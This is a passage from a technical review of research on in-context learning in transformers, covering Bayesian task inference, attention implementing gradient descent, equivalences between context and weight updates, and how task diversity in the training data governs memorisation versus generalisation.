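Here r and s are the priors of the right task and its rivals, a and b are the probabilities that those tasks give to a correct example, and K measures how much the model extracts from each example. With r = 0.1, s = 0.9, a = 0.95, b = 0.05 and K = 1, the formula reproduces the flipped-sentiment calculation, giving the flipped label a probability of 66% after one example.

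Arora and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 5% of each learning curve for small models trained on Xie and colleagues' artificial text. It predicted the remaining 95% better than three formulas with no Bayesian basis. But on seven Gemma and Llama models with up to 405 billion weights, most differences between the formulas were not statistically significant. The researchers therefore describe the Bayesian account as compatible with real models' behavior, but do not claim to have proved it.

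These tests all concern evidence from examples, but prompts usually describe the task too. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) treats a description as a prior and measures its value as the number of demonstrations it could replace. In a regression problem with five unknown coefficients, a precise and fully reliable description is worth about 106 demonstrations. If one description in ten is for the wrong task, the same description is worth fewer than five, because nothing in the prompt yet shows whether it applies. When the prompt already contains 100 demonstrations, which help show whether the description applies, adding it is worth another 83.5.

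Small transformers trained on this problem came close to the ideal. Pretrained language models made too little use of very precise descriptions when they answered immediately, and most came close to the ideal only when they could write out their reasoning first. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same pattern in games of 20 Questions and in an invented world of proteins with made-up names and random probabilities. The models generally violated Bayes' rule when they answered without reasoning. Reasoning models computed exact answers in the simpler protein worlds and, when they could run code, closely approximated answers that have no exact formula.

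These results are encouraging for getting models to weigh evidence correctly, but they give little support to Xie and colleagues' explanation. A model that writes out Bayes' rule and calculates with it is applying a method it learned from text, whereas their explanation concerns inference that happens implicitly as the model predicts the next token. The experiments suggest that this implicit inference is roughly Bayesian, but with a distorted prior and a preference for recent evidence.

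### Tasks with a prior of zero

If in-context learning is inference over tasks from pretraining, a model could seemingly never infer a new one. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) state this objection formally in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*. A task with zero prior probability has zero posterior probability after any number of examples, so the ideal predictor can only blend the predictions of tasks it already has. Xie and colleagues' networks failed on new concepts, as one would expect from this objection.

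However, a prior of exactly zero is a stronger condition than absence from the training text. In Lin and Lee's clusters, every exact slope, including 0.5, has zero probability because there are infinitely many possible slopes. The predictor can still approach 0.5 because the slopes close to it together have nonzero probability. A trained network's effective prior may also be broader than its training data. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes transformers that imitated a Bayesian predictor even on classes of functions absent from pretraining.

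Many language tasks are chains of familiar ones, as in the explanation Li and colleagues proposed, though language tasks rarely lie on a line between other tasks. A prior that covers the separate steps and the possibility of chaining them gives some probability to the combination, even if no pretraining document contained it. Xie and colleagues similarly suggested that a model could handle some unseen concepts if it learned general operations, such as copying and reordering, separately from the content they apply to.

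Tong and colleagues analyzed the case where a model carries out a new task as a series of known subtasks. At each step the model only has to identify a subtask with a nonzero prior, so it doesn't matter that the whole task has a prior of zero. The chance of misidentifying a subtask falls exponentially as demonstrations accumulate, but the errors from each step add up. If each of ten steps contributes an error of 1%, the total error is at most 10%, and one badly learned step can spoil the result.

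The researchers illustrated this with seven-digit addition on the three-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2. One plan broke the sum into six-digit addition, one-digit addition, multiplication by 10 and a final combining step, and the researchers gave the model extra training on each operation. Another plan included seven-digit additions, which the model could not do reliably. This plan led to worse results than asking for the answer directly. The experiment supports the claim that how well a decomposition works depends on how well the model can do each step. It does not show that a model can find a useful decomposition by itself, because the researchers supplied the plans.

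The same paper considers instructions that never accompanied the intended task in pretraining. Under strict Bayesian inference, one such instruction would reduce the probability of the right task to zero. Tong and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the model generalizes smoothly from familiar wordings to unfamiliar ones, so that a strange instruction counts as strong but finite evidence against the task. Consistent examples can outweigh this evidence if the instruction stays the same throughout the prompt, but the evidence against the task grows with the prompt if every example has a different misleading instruction.

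In their test, a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights saw up to 50 three-digit sums written with the wrong operator. The model's probabilities for the right digits settled down as examples accumulated when "×" always stood for addition, but still jumped sharply in long prompts when the operator varied between "×", "/" and "−".

### When inference becomes learning

A prior over combinations can be very broad. A model that knows 1,000 operations and can chain any three of them has a billion possible tasks. If each "yes" or "no" label eliminates about half of the remaining candidates, about 30 clean examples can identify the right one, and doubling the number of tasks requires only one more example. The computation is harder, because checking a billion candidates one by one for every prompt is infeasible.

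The limiting case is a prior over all computer programs in which each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. Ray Solomonoff developed this idea in the 1960s. Every rule a computer can follow then has a nonzero prior. If the true rule needs 100 more bits than a simpler rival, it can overtake that rival after about 100 examples that each favour it two to one. No machine can do this inference exactly. It uses the same formula as choosing between five concepts, but it would be strange to call it lookup.

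Bayesian inference is also compatible with the learning algorithms that are supposedly rival explanations. If Lin and Lee's prior has a single cluster centred on zero, the Bayesian prediction is the same as that of ridge regression, a standard method for fitting lines that favours small coefficients. A network that computes this prediction is both fitting a line to the examples and averaging over all the lines in its prior.

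| What the prior covers | What the examples do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Five concepts | Select one | Any sixth concept |
| Clusters of linear functions | Select a cluster, then adjust the function | Relationships that are not linear |
| Chains of known operations | Identify each operation | Tasks that need an unknown operation |
| All computer programs | Favour the shortest programs that fit | Nothing computable, given unlimited computation |

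Lookup and learning therefore differ in degree, depending on how broad the prior is. Showing that a model is Bayesian would not by itself establish how broad its prior is. A theorem of Bruno de Finetti, which Falck and colleagues use in their argument, implies that any predictor that consistently treats the order of the examples as irrelevant is equivalent to a Bayesian one with some prior, which may be arbitrarily narrow or broad.

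## Can training on sequence prediction alone produce a learning algorithm?

The breadth of a language model's prior is hard to establish because nobody has a list of the tasks in its training text. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues avoided this problem in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) by generating the training data themselves. They trained transformers from scratch on sequences of numbers and tested them on functions that had not occurred in training. The transformers learned these functions from examples in the prompt about as well as standard statistical methods do.

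### Learning functions from examples

Each training sequence was a small dataset. For each one, the researchers drew a new random linear function, which multiplies each of 20 input numbers by its own coefficient and adds the results. They then drew random inputs, computed the outputs and listed each input followed by its output. The transformer had to predict each output from its input and the pairs before it. It had 9.5 million weights and trained on about 32 million functions.

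The best method for this problem is least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimise the sum of the squared errors on the examples. With 20 unknown coefficients and no noise, it recovers the function exactly after 20 examples. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. With fewer than 20 examples, many functions fit the data equally well, and the transformer's error was still close to that of least squares.

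Garg and colleagues considered whether the transformer could be retrieving a similar function from its training. The best match among the 32 million training functions would leave an error of about 0.2, over 300 times the transformer's actual error. They also trained a version on only 10,000 functions, used repeatedly. The best match among those would leave an error of about 0.5, but this transformer did nearly as well on new functions as the original.

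The transformer was not told how to fit a linear function, but its training began with functions of only five inputs and gradually added more. It could learn functions of 20 inputs without this gradual increase, but with 50 inputs it made almost no progress in the same number of steps unless it started with easier functions.

The researchers then trained separate transformers on three other families of functions, all with 20 inputs.

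| Family | Examples in the prompt | Transformer's error | Error of other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear functions that use only 3 of the inputs | 10 | 0.09 | 0.08 (Lasso, a method suited to such functions) |
| Decision trees that ask four yes-or-no questions in a row | 100 | 0.12 | 0.62 (XGBoost, a widely used method for trees) |
| Neural networks with 100 hidden units | 100 | 0.17 | 0.17 (a network of the same design trained on the examples) |

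The comparison is uneven for decision trees, where the transformer's result looks the most impressive. The transformer had trained on millions of trees of exactly this shape, while XGBoost is a general method that started with no information about them. These trees depend only on whether each input is positive or negative, and when the researchers gave XGBoost just the signs, its error halved to 0.31. The transformer's error was still lower, probably in part because its training had specialized it for one kind of tree.

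The transformer trained on neural networks also learned linear functions, which were not in its training data. Its error on them was 0.01 after 100 examples, compared with 0.003 for a neural network trained on the same examples and zero for least squares.

### Shifted inputs

If a transformer has learned a general method for fitting linear functions, it should still work when the inputs differ from those in training. Garg and colleagues tested this on the transformer trained on linear functions. Least squares would make no error in any of the tests below.

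| Change to the prompt | Error after 40 examples |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0006 |
| All inputs lie in a 10-dimensional subspace | 0.0006 |
| Each coordinate keeps one sign in all the examples, but not in the new input | 0.004 |
| Coefficients a third or three times the usual size | 0.001 and 0.03 |
| Inputs half or twice the usual size | 0.01 and 0.04 |
| Inputs a third or three times the usual size | 0.30 and 0.58 |

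The transformer stayed accurate under several of these changes. The test with fixed signs also rules out a method that copies the output of the most similar example, since the new input is far from all the examples. But the transformer's large errors on very small and very large inputs show that it was not computing exact least squares. When some directions in the input space varied much more than others, it matched least squares for the first ten examples and then stopped improving.

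### How attention can carry out gradient descent

Test scores do not show how the network produces its answers. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) and *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) showed that a transformer could arrive at its answers by gradient descent, the method researchers use to train neural networks. Gradient descent calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

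Suppose the prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the learner fits a line y = wx, starting from w = 0. The error to reduce is half the sum of the squares:

L(w) = ½ × [(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)²]

The slope of the loss is (w − 2) × 1 + (2w − 4) × 2, which equals −10 at w = 0. With a step size of 0.1, one step moves w to 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.0. For a new input of x = 3, the prediction is 3.0.

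An attention layer can produce the same number without calculating w. Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. From each token, it computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It scores every earlier token by multiplying that token's key with the current token's query, then adds up the values, weighted by their scores. Before adding the values, standard attention converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, a step called softmax that linear attention skips.

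Suppose that each token holds a complete example, and that the layer's weights make its key equal to x and its value equal to y. If the query of the new input is its own x, and the layer multiplies the result by 0.1, the output is:

0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3.0

The two calculations give the same result because they contain the same products. Gradient descent adds up x × y over the examples and then multiplies the sum by the new input, while attention multiplies by the new input before adding.

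In a second step of gradient descent, the slope is −5, so w rises to 1.5 and the prediction to 4.5. A second attention layer can do the same if the first layer has also subtracted its predictions from the examples' outputs, leaving (1, 1) and (2, 2). The same sum over these examples is 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5, which added to the first layer's 3 gives 4.5. Least squares finds w = 2 directly and predicts 6. Each step of gradient descent here halves the gap between the prediction and 6, so ten steps give 5.99.

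Von Oswald and colleagues' construction needs one linear attention layer for each step of gradient descent. Akyürek and colleagues found weights that make a standard transformer take such a step over several layers, and other weights that update a ridge regression with one example. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) gives weights that carry out ridge regression and least squares to any desired precision. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gives weights for linear attention that compute the exact least-squares answer to a simple regression problem.

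### Does training find these weights?

A proof that such weights exist does not show that training finds them. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) likewise notes that a model might be able to express a precise algorithm and still fail to learn it from data. Even if training does find such weights in small networks, large language models might work in some other way.

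The evidence is strong for the simplest network. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on random linear functions with ten inputs. After a correction for scale, the trained weights were so close to the constructed ones that the average of the two sets performed just as well. The trained layer also failed in the same way as gradient descent, whose fixed step size only suits inputs of a certain size. In the example above, tripling the inputs while keeping y = 2x gives (3, 6) and (6, 12), and a single step then overshoots to w = 9 instead of 2. When the researchers enlarged the inputs, both methods' errors rose together. This is better evidence than matching correct answers, which any good method would produce. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) gives a mathematical reason to expect this result. Its theorem covers this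 kind of layer and, according to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), applies to inputs drawn from a bell curve.

The evidence is weaker for deeper networks. Von Oswald and colleagues found that networks with five layers of linear attention did better than five steps of gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs between steps, but only after the researchers tuned a separate step size and transformation for each layer. The simple correction for scale was no longer enough to make averaging the trained and constructed weights work. With softmax attention, the resemblance to gradient descent was weaker still. The researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning, but suggested that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms. They described their trained transformers as mesa-optimisers, which are trained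 networks that themselves run an optimisation process.

Akyürek and colleagues trained standard transformers on linear functions with eight inputs and compared their answers with those of textbook methods. One-layer transformers came closest to a single step of gradient descent but did not match it well. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. When they added noise to the outputs, the transformer's answers matched ridge regression tuned optimally for that amount of noise. This is also the Bayesian prediction for such data, so the transformer behaved as if it had learned both the range of likely functions and how much weight to give the examples.

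The researchers also looked for traces of the calculation inside a 16-layer transformer. They trained a probe, a small separate network, to read particular quantities from the transformer's internal activity. The probe could recover the sum of x × y over the examples (10 in the example above) from about layer 7 and the fitted coefficients from about layer 12, which is the order in which a textbook algorithm would compute them. Akyürek and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and a probe can show that a quantity is present but not that the transformer uses it.

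In the worked example, ten steps of gradient descent predict 5.99 and least squares predicts 6, so it is hard to tell the two methods apart by comparing answers alone. The two groups therefore don't necessarily disagree about deep networks, even though one found a form of gradient descent and the other found least squares.

A multi-step method could also explain the results of Garg and colleagues. If the transformer's step sizes were tuned to its training inputs, larger coefficients would do little harm because every prediction would grow in proportion, but larger inputs would make the steps overshoot. The errors follow this pattern, although the researchers did not test this explanation.

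Other evidence suggests that the learned procedure differs from any textbook method. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites experiments in which transformers trained on least-squares problems failed when the kind of prompt changed, and interprets the failures as a sign of memorisation. The failures rule out exact least squares, but a learned algorithm with settings tuned to its training data would also fail, as the single attention layer did. A 2024 finding described in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) is harder to reconcile with a textbook algorithm. Prompts designed to mislead one trained transformer mostly failed to mislead the classical methods, or even other transformers trained from a different random start. The transformers therefore seem to use different procedures to reach similar answers.

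What a transformer learns also depends on its training data. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) found that a measure of how well the training tasks match the test tasks predicts how accurately transformers solve new regression problems.

### Gradient descent in language models

In all these experiments, every training sequence was itself a learning problem, and the test problems were of the same general kind. A language model trains on ordinary text, in which few passages are learning problems. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that results from models trained on learning problems are weak evidence about models trained on ordinary text. They mainly tested the seven-billion-weight version of LLaMA.

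Shen and colleagues also point out that, for a model of LLaMA's size, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would require over 99.99% of the entries in the matrices that produce keys and queries to be zero, while LLaMA's matrices have far fewer entries near zero. This is weak evidence, because the construction is not unique. Von Oswald and colleagues note that only certain products of the matrices have to match, and two matrices full of non-zero entries can have a product that is mostly zeros. Shen and colleagues also observed that GPT-J's ability to learn in context stayed roughly constant over a stretch of its training while its weights kept changing, so a full explanation would have to cover many different sets of weights.

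Shen and colleagues have a stronger argument, based on the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient descent adds up the errors on all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference, but LLaMA's predictions changed when the researchers rearranged eight demonstrations of a news-topic task. *Beyond the Black Box* offers a possible reply. In most language models, each token can draw only on earlier ones, and under that restriction the construction becomes a version of gradient descent that processes the examples one at a time, so their order can matter. Shen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection by testing two variants of gradient descent that can depend on order, and LLaMA was considerably more sensitive to order than either.

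They also directly compared prompting LLaMA with one to eight demonstrations and fine-tuning it on the same demonstrations by gradient descent, looking at the ten most probable next tokens in each case. The prompted and fine-tuned models' lists overlapped less than the lists from two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On film reviews, its accuracy was 49% with eight demonstrations and 75% with 512. The prompted model generally did better than the one fine-tuned on the same few demonstrations.

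This is good evidence against the claim, made by some earlier researchers, that in-context learning is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model, at least for LLaMA. It is much weaker evidence against gradient descent on some small model inside the large one. Shen and colleagues could not search every subset of the weights, so they fine-tuned only the value matrix in a single layer, either in the middle of the network or near its output. They concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

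Newer constructions have a similar limitation. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) shows that when a prompt contains a model's earlier answers and their scores, attention can imitate a method for learning from rewards. The match is exact only under simplifying conditions.

### Context as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, took a different approach that works for nearly any prompt. In a transformer, a small feed-forward network follows each attention layer and processes the attention layer's output for each token separately. The prompt affects this network only by changing its input. Dherin and colleagues proved that, for any one token, a change to the network's first weight matrix W would have exactly the same effect as the prompt. If a is the attention output without the context and a′ is the output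 with it, the smallest such change is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ ÷ ‖a‖²

where aᵀ is a written as a row and ‖a‖² is the sum of its squared entries. The formula works whenever a is not zero. It gives a matrix of rank one, the simplest kind of non-zero matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. In standard transformers, a second adjustment is also necessary because the attention output bypasses the feed-forward network as well as passing through it.

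For example, suppose W is a single row (3, 1), and the context changes the attention output from (1, 0) to (1, 2). The product of the row and the output then rises from 3 to 5. Changing the row to (5, 1) and leaving out the context also gives 5.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to the designs of current language models, including Gemma and Llama. In tests on Gemma 3 models with one and four billion weights, the model with altered weights and no prompt produced almost exactly the same probabilities as the original model with the prompt.

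This equivalence does not prove that the model learns anything from its prompt. Dherin and colleagues call the update implicit because the model never computes it. A researcher can calculate it only by running the model with the full prompt and working backwards from the result. Infinitely many other changes to the weights would also have the same effect.

The equivalence also holds when there is nothing to learn. It applies to a network with random weights, and one of Goldwaser and colleagues' test prompts only asked for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot. Dherin and colleagues showed that it also applies to recurrent networks, an older design that is usually worse at in-context learning. Because the equivalence holds for both good and bad learners, it cannot explain why some of them learn.

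Dherin and colleagues also describe the change produced by each new token in the prompt as a step of gradient descent. They acknowledge that this description is a matter of algebra, because any series of changes can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen error. For linear attention with specially chosen weights, that error becomes the ordinary squared error on the examples, and the result is the same kind of single step as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction.

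Finally, the weight change differs for each token. In the example above, suppose another token has an attention output of (1, 1) without the context and (1, 2) with it. The correct result is again 5, but applying the altered row (5, 1) to (1, 1) gives 6. Training normally produces one set of weights that works for every input, while this method needs a new set for every prediction.

Two experiments on small transformers trained on linear regression provide better evidence of learning. In one, Dherin and colleagues compared the implicit weight changes with actual fine-tuning on the same examples. Both reduced the error at a similar rate and changed the weights in similar directions. In the other, they fitted a single weight change to as many as 100 inputs at once. It approximated the prompt's effect on 100 new inputs, and the approximation improved as they fitted it to more inputs. In this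 one-layer network, a fixed weight change could therefore store much of what the prompt's examples conveyed about the function.

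## What in the training data makes a model learn to learn instead of memorising tasks?

Most of the transformers that learned to fit linear functions were trained on a new function in almost every sequence, so memorising any one function would have helped them little. Ordinary text repeats the same words, facts and tasks more often, and a model can predict them either by storing them in its weights or by working them out from the context each time. Researchers have built small datasets in which both strategies work to find out which features of the data favour each one.

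### Bursts and rare items

Words in natural text come in bursts. A surname that most books never mention may appear on every page of one biography. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this pattern encourages in-context learning, using Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. A training sequence contained eight drawings with numerical labels and a ninth whose label the transformer had to predict. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training.

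In bursty sequences, the ninth character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the transformer could either copy the character's label from the context or recall it. In the other sequences, the researchers picked every character at random, so the transformer nearly always had to recall the label.

The researchers then tested the two abilities separately. To measure in-context learning, they used characters that had not appeared in training and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random for each sequence. To measure recall, they used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the ninth character out of the context.

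As the share of bursty sequences in the training data rose, the transformer learned better from context and recalled labels less well. Raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. So did giving each character several possible labels but using only one of them within any sequence. Using 20 drawings of each character instead of one also strengthened in-context learning. This surprised the researchers, because varied drawings are harder to classify. The variation hampered recall more than it hampered copying from the context.

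In these experiments, transformers were good at both only when some characters were much more common than others. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the second most common item occurs half as often as the first and the hundredth a hundredth as often. A transformer trained on this data memorised the common characters and learned new ones from context. Word frequencies in many languages roughly follow the same law. Recurrent networks with as many weights did not learn from context on the same data, so the architecture matters too. People seem to respond to training data similarly. *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* (Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield, 2026) varied the diversity and redundancy of the examples in a rule-learning task and found very similar effects in transformers and 530 human participants.

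The Omniglot test requires only a simple kind of learning. A transformer can pass it by finding the most similar drawing in the context and copying its label, without working out a general rule.

### From memorising tasks to learning them

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they mixed the pixel values using a random matrix and shuffled the ten labels. The transformer read labelled examples from one task and predicted the label of the next image. Its behaviour depended on how many tasks it had trained on.

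| Number of training tasks | Training tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Accurate from the first image, with no gain from examples | No gain from examples |
| Medium | Improves with examples | No gain from examples |
| Large | Improves with examples | Improves with examples |

When trained on a medium number of tasks, the transformer used the examples only to identify which memorised task they came from. It could learn new tasks only if it was large enough and had been trained on at least 8,192 tasks.

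The learned method also worked, within limits, on other kinds of images. After 99 examples, a transformer trained only on digits correctly classified 62% of clothing pictures and 53% of Japanese characters. A network trained by gradient descent on the same examples got 51% and 38% right. On small colour photographs, the transformer got only 19% right, compared with 10% for guessing. A recurrent network did far worse than the transformer even on digits. Kirsch and colleagues found that performance depended more on how much memory a network could use when making a prediction than on its number of weights.

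### The task-diversity threshold

Linear regression has a known best answer to compare a transformer with, which image tasks lack. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, used linear regression to measure how many tasks a transformer needs. Each task was a linear function with eight coefficients drawn from a bell curve. They fixed a set of tasks before training and built every training sequence from one of them, with new inputs and new noise each time.

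They compared the transformer with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor assumes that the prompt comes from one of the training tasks. It averages their coefficients, giving each task a weight proportional to

exp(−(sum of the task's squared errors on the examples) ÷ 2σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. No predictor can do better on the training tasks. The other is ridge regression, which is the best possible predictor when the task can be any function drawn from the bell curve. For a function with one coefficient, its estimate is

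(sum of x × y) ÷ (sum of x² + σ²)

For example, suppose the training set contains only the slopes 1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt comes from a new function with slope 0.5. For simplicity, every example in the prompt is the point (1, 0.5).

| Examples | Slope estimated by the memorising predictor | Slope estimated by ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
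| 2 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.49 |

Extra examples only make the memorising predictor more certain of the wrong slope, while ridge regression approaches the right one.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising predictor, accurate on those tasks and poor on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. It then did much better than the memorising predictor on new tasks, but had higher error on the training tasks.

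The researchers then trained on more sequences without adding any tasks. The extra repetition encouraged memorising when there were fewer than about 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, but with 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more it made the transformer resemble ridge regression even more closely, so the threshold lay between these two numbers. The standard training run had already included each of the 2¹⁵ tasks about 3,900 times, so the transformer had plenty of opportunity to memorise them. For a smaller network, the threshold was between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks.

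The threshold rose slowly as the tasks became more complex, from roughly 2¹⁴ with eight coefficients to 2¹⁵ with 16 and 2¹⁶ with 32. The number of possible tasks grows much faster. Even if each coefficient could take only two values, there would be 256 combinations with eight coefficients and over four billion with 32. The transformer therefore could not have succeeded by storing tasks close to every possible one.

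Another possible explanation is that the transformer stored the training tasks imprecisely, and the blurred copies happened to cover the gaps between them. Raventós and colleagues tested this by giving the memorising predictor tasks blurred by the amount that worked best on new tasks, but the transformer still did better than this predictor.

Garg and colleagues' transformer did well on new functions after training on only 10,000. This does not contradict the threshold, because a transformer trained on too few tasks can still do well on new ones for a while before further training pushes it towards memorising.

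Raventós and colleagues call this behaviour non-Bayesian because it departs from the Bayesian predictor for the training tasks. But ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a different prior. Above the threshold, the transformer acquired a prior much broader than its training data.

### Tasks outside the pretraining mixture

The new tasks in that experiment came from the same bell curve as the training tasks. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (2023), Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni looked at tasks of a different kind. They first trained a transformer on a mixture of two families of linear functions, one that used all 20 inputs and one that used only two. The transformer identified the right family from the examples and did about as well on each as a transformer trained on that family alone.

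Yadlowsky and colleagues then trained transformers on straight lines and sine waves and tested them on weighted sums of the two. The predictions were reasonable when one part dominated but erratic when both contributed substantially, even though the transformers handled lines and waves well separately. They also handled sine waves at frequencies that were rare in training, but failed at extreme frequencies that almost never appeared there. Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning may depend more on how much the pretraining data covers than on any general ability of transformers.

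These results are compatible with the threshold. Training on thousands of different lines and waves can teach a transformer to fit any line or wave, but nothing in that training rewards adding them together. A mixture of two families is also far less diverse than ordinary text, so the failure to combine them does not rule out more general learning from more diverse data.

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, measured how widely training tasks must spread for a transformer to generalize beyond them. They used linear functions with ten coefficients whose squares add up to one, so each function is a point on a sphere in ten-dimensional space. The training tasks came from a cap around one pole, and the test tasks could come from anywhere on the sphere. When the edge of the cap was less than about 120° from the pole, the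 transformers did well inside the cap and worse outside it. Beyond about 120°, or about 135° with noisy data, they did equally well everywhere.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because in ten dimensions a cap of 120° covers about 94% of the surface. But even transformers trained on a cap of 45°, which covers less than 1%, had some success on tasks outside it. For an outside task, a Bayesian predictor restricted to tasks in the cap can at best pick the nearest one. The transformers outperformed this predictor on tasks near the opposite pole. Specialising also had an advantage, since transformers trained on narrow caps beat least squares on tasks inside those caps when the prompt contained few examples.

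Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of tasks. Transformers trained on few tasks learned only those tasks. Transformers trained on many tasks from a narrow cap of the sphere could learn new tasks within that cap, but they needed many tasks from a wide cap to learn new ones from the whole sphere. Task diversity therefore depends on how widely the tasks are spread as well as how many there are.

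More diversity in the training tasks does not always help. Letey and colleagues derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified attention layer trained on linear regression. When the test tasks mostly used coefficients that had been small in training, adding training tasks could increase the error. They also found cases where the best training tasks had a different distribution from the test tasks.

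*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) examines how often extreme tasks should appear in training. A value more than five units from the centre occurs about once in 1.7 million draws from a standard bell curve, but about once in 65 draws from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard example of a heavy-tailed distribution. The paper's theory implies that heavier tails make it easier to identify the right task when test tasks differ from training tasks, because the model assigns a higher probability to unusual tasks. But when training data are limited, heavier tails also make the model generalise worse to new tasks and sequences. Experiments on randomly fluctuating processes supported this trade-off.

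### How in-context learning can fade

In the Omniglot experiments, Chan and colleagues stopped training after 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), Singh, Chan and colleagues trained for up to 50 million. In-context learning kept improving for a time after 500,000 steps, then gradually disappeared as the transformer came to rely on its weights instead. The decline could not be detected from the training error, which kept falling throughout.

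Singh and colleagues made every training sequence bursty, so the transformer could have solved the whole training task by copying labels from the context. In-context learning still faded as training continued. Making the network deeper did not prevent this. Training on more characters slowed the decline, as did moderately uneven character frequencies, but very uneven frequencies stopped in-context learning from appearing. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, seemed to prevent the decline. The researchers also replaced the character drawings with the numerical codes that LLaMA models use for tokens, and in-context learning still faded whenever it appeared.

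*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation using a simplified model, in which a gate chooses between a predictor that uses the weights and one that uses the context. Early in training, most characters are still unfamiliar, so the context-based predictor does better. After enough repetitions, even rare characters become familiar, and the gate can favour the weight-based predictor.

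### Two circuits in competition

Gibson, Cui and Reddy traced memorising and generalising to separate circuits in a two-layer transformer (*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, *Physical Review X*, November 2026). They used sequences made from ten possible symbols. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, a random process in which the current symbol determines the probabilities of the next. They fixed the set of chains before training.

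A predictor can handle any chain, including new ones, by counting which symbols have followed the current one earlier in the sequence. The transformer did this with an induction head. The transformer's first attention layer records at each position the symbol before it. The second layer finds the positions whose recorded symbol matches the current one and averages the symbols there. If the current symbol is C, the average shows how often each symbol has followed C.

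A predictor that has memorised the training chains can use the sequence to identify the chain and then apply its stored probabilities. It needs fewer symbols to predict well than a predictor that learns the probabilities from the sequence, but it fails on new chains. The circuit that identifies the chain, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head, converts each pair of neighbouring symbols into a list of numbers and averages the lists over the sequence. A feed-forward network then combines this average, called a task vector, with the current symbol to predict the next one. When the researchers took the task vector from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the transformer was reading a sequence from another, the predictions followed the first chain.

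Which circuit won depended on the number of chains in training.

| Chains in training | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | Memorises the chains and never learns to predict new ones well |
| About 94 to 7,000 | Learns to predict new chains, then loses the ability as it memorises |
| More than about 7,000 | Keeps the ability to predict new chains |

The lower boundary results from competition between the induction head and memorisation. The induction head takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, while memorising takes longer with more chains. Whichever circuit predicts better early on receives most of the later training, which holds the other back. Slowing the formation of the induction head roughly doubled the boundary, and speeding up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was reading raised the boundary tenfold.

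The upper boundary seems to result from limited capacity. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one layer from the part that turns task vectors into predictions cut the number of chains the circuit could handle tenfold. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, since no experiment can show that a transformer would never memorise its chains with more training.

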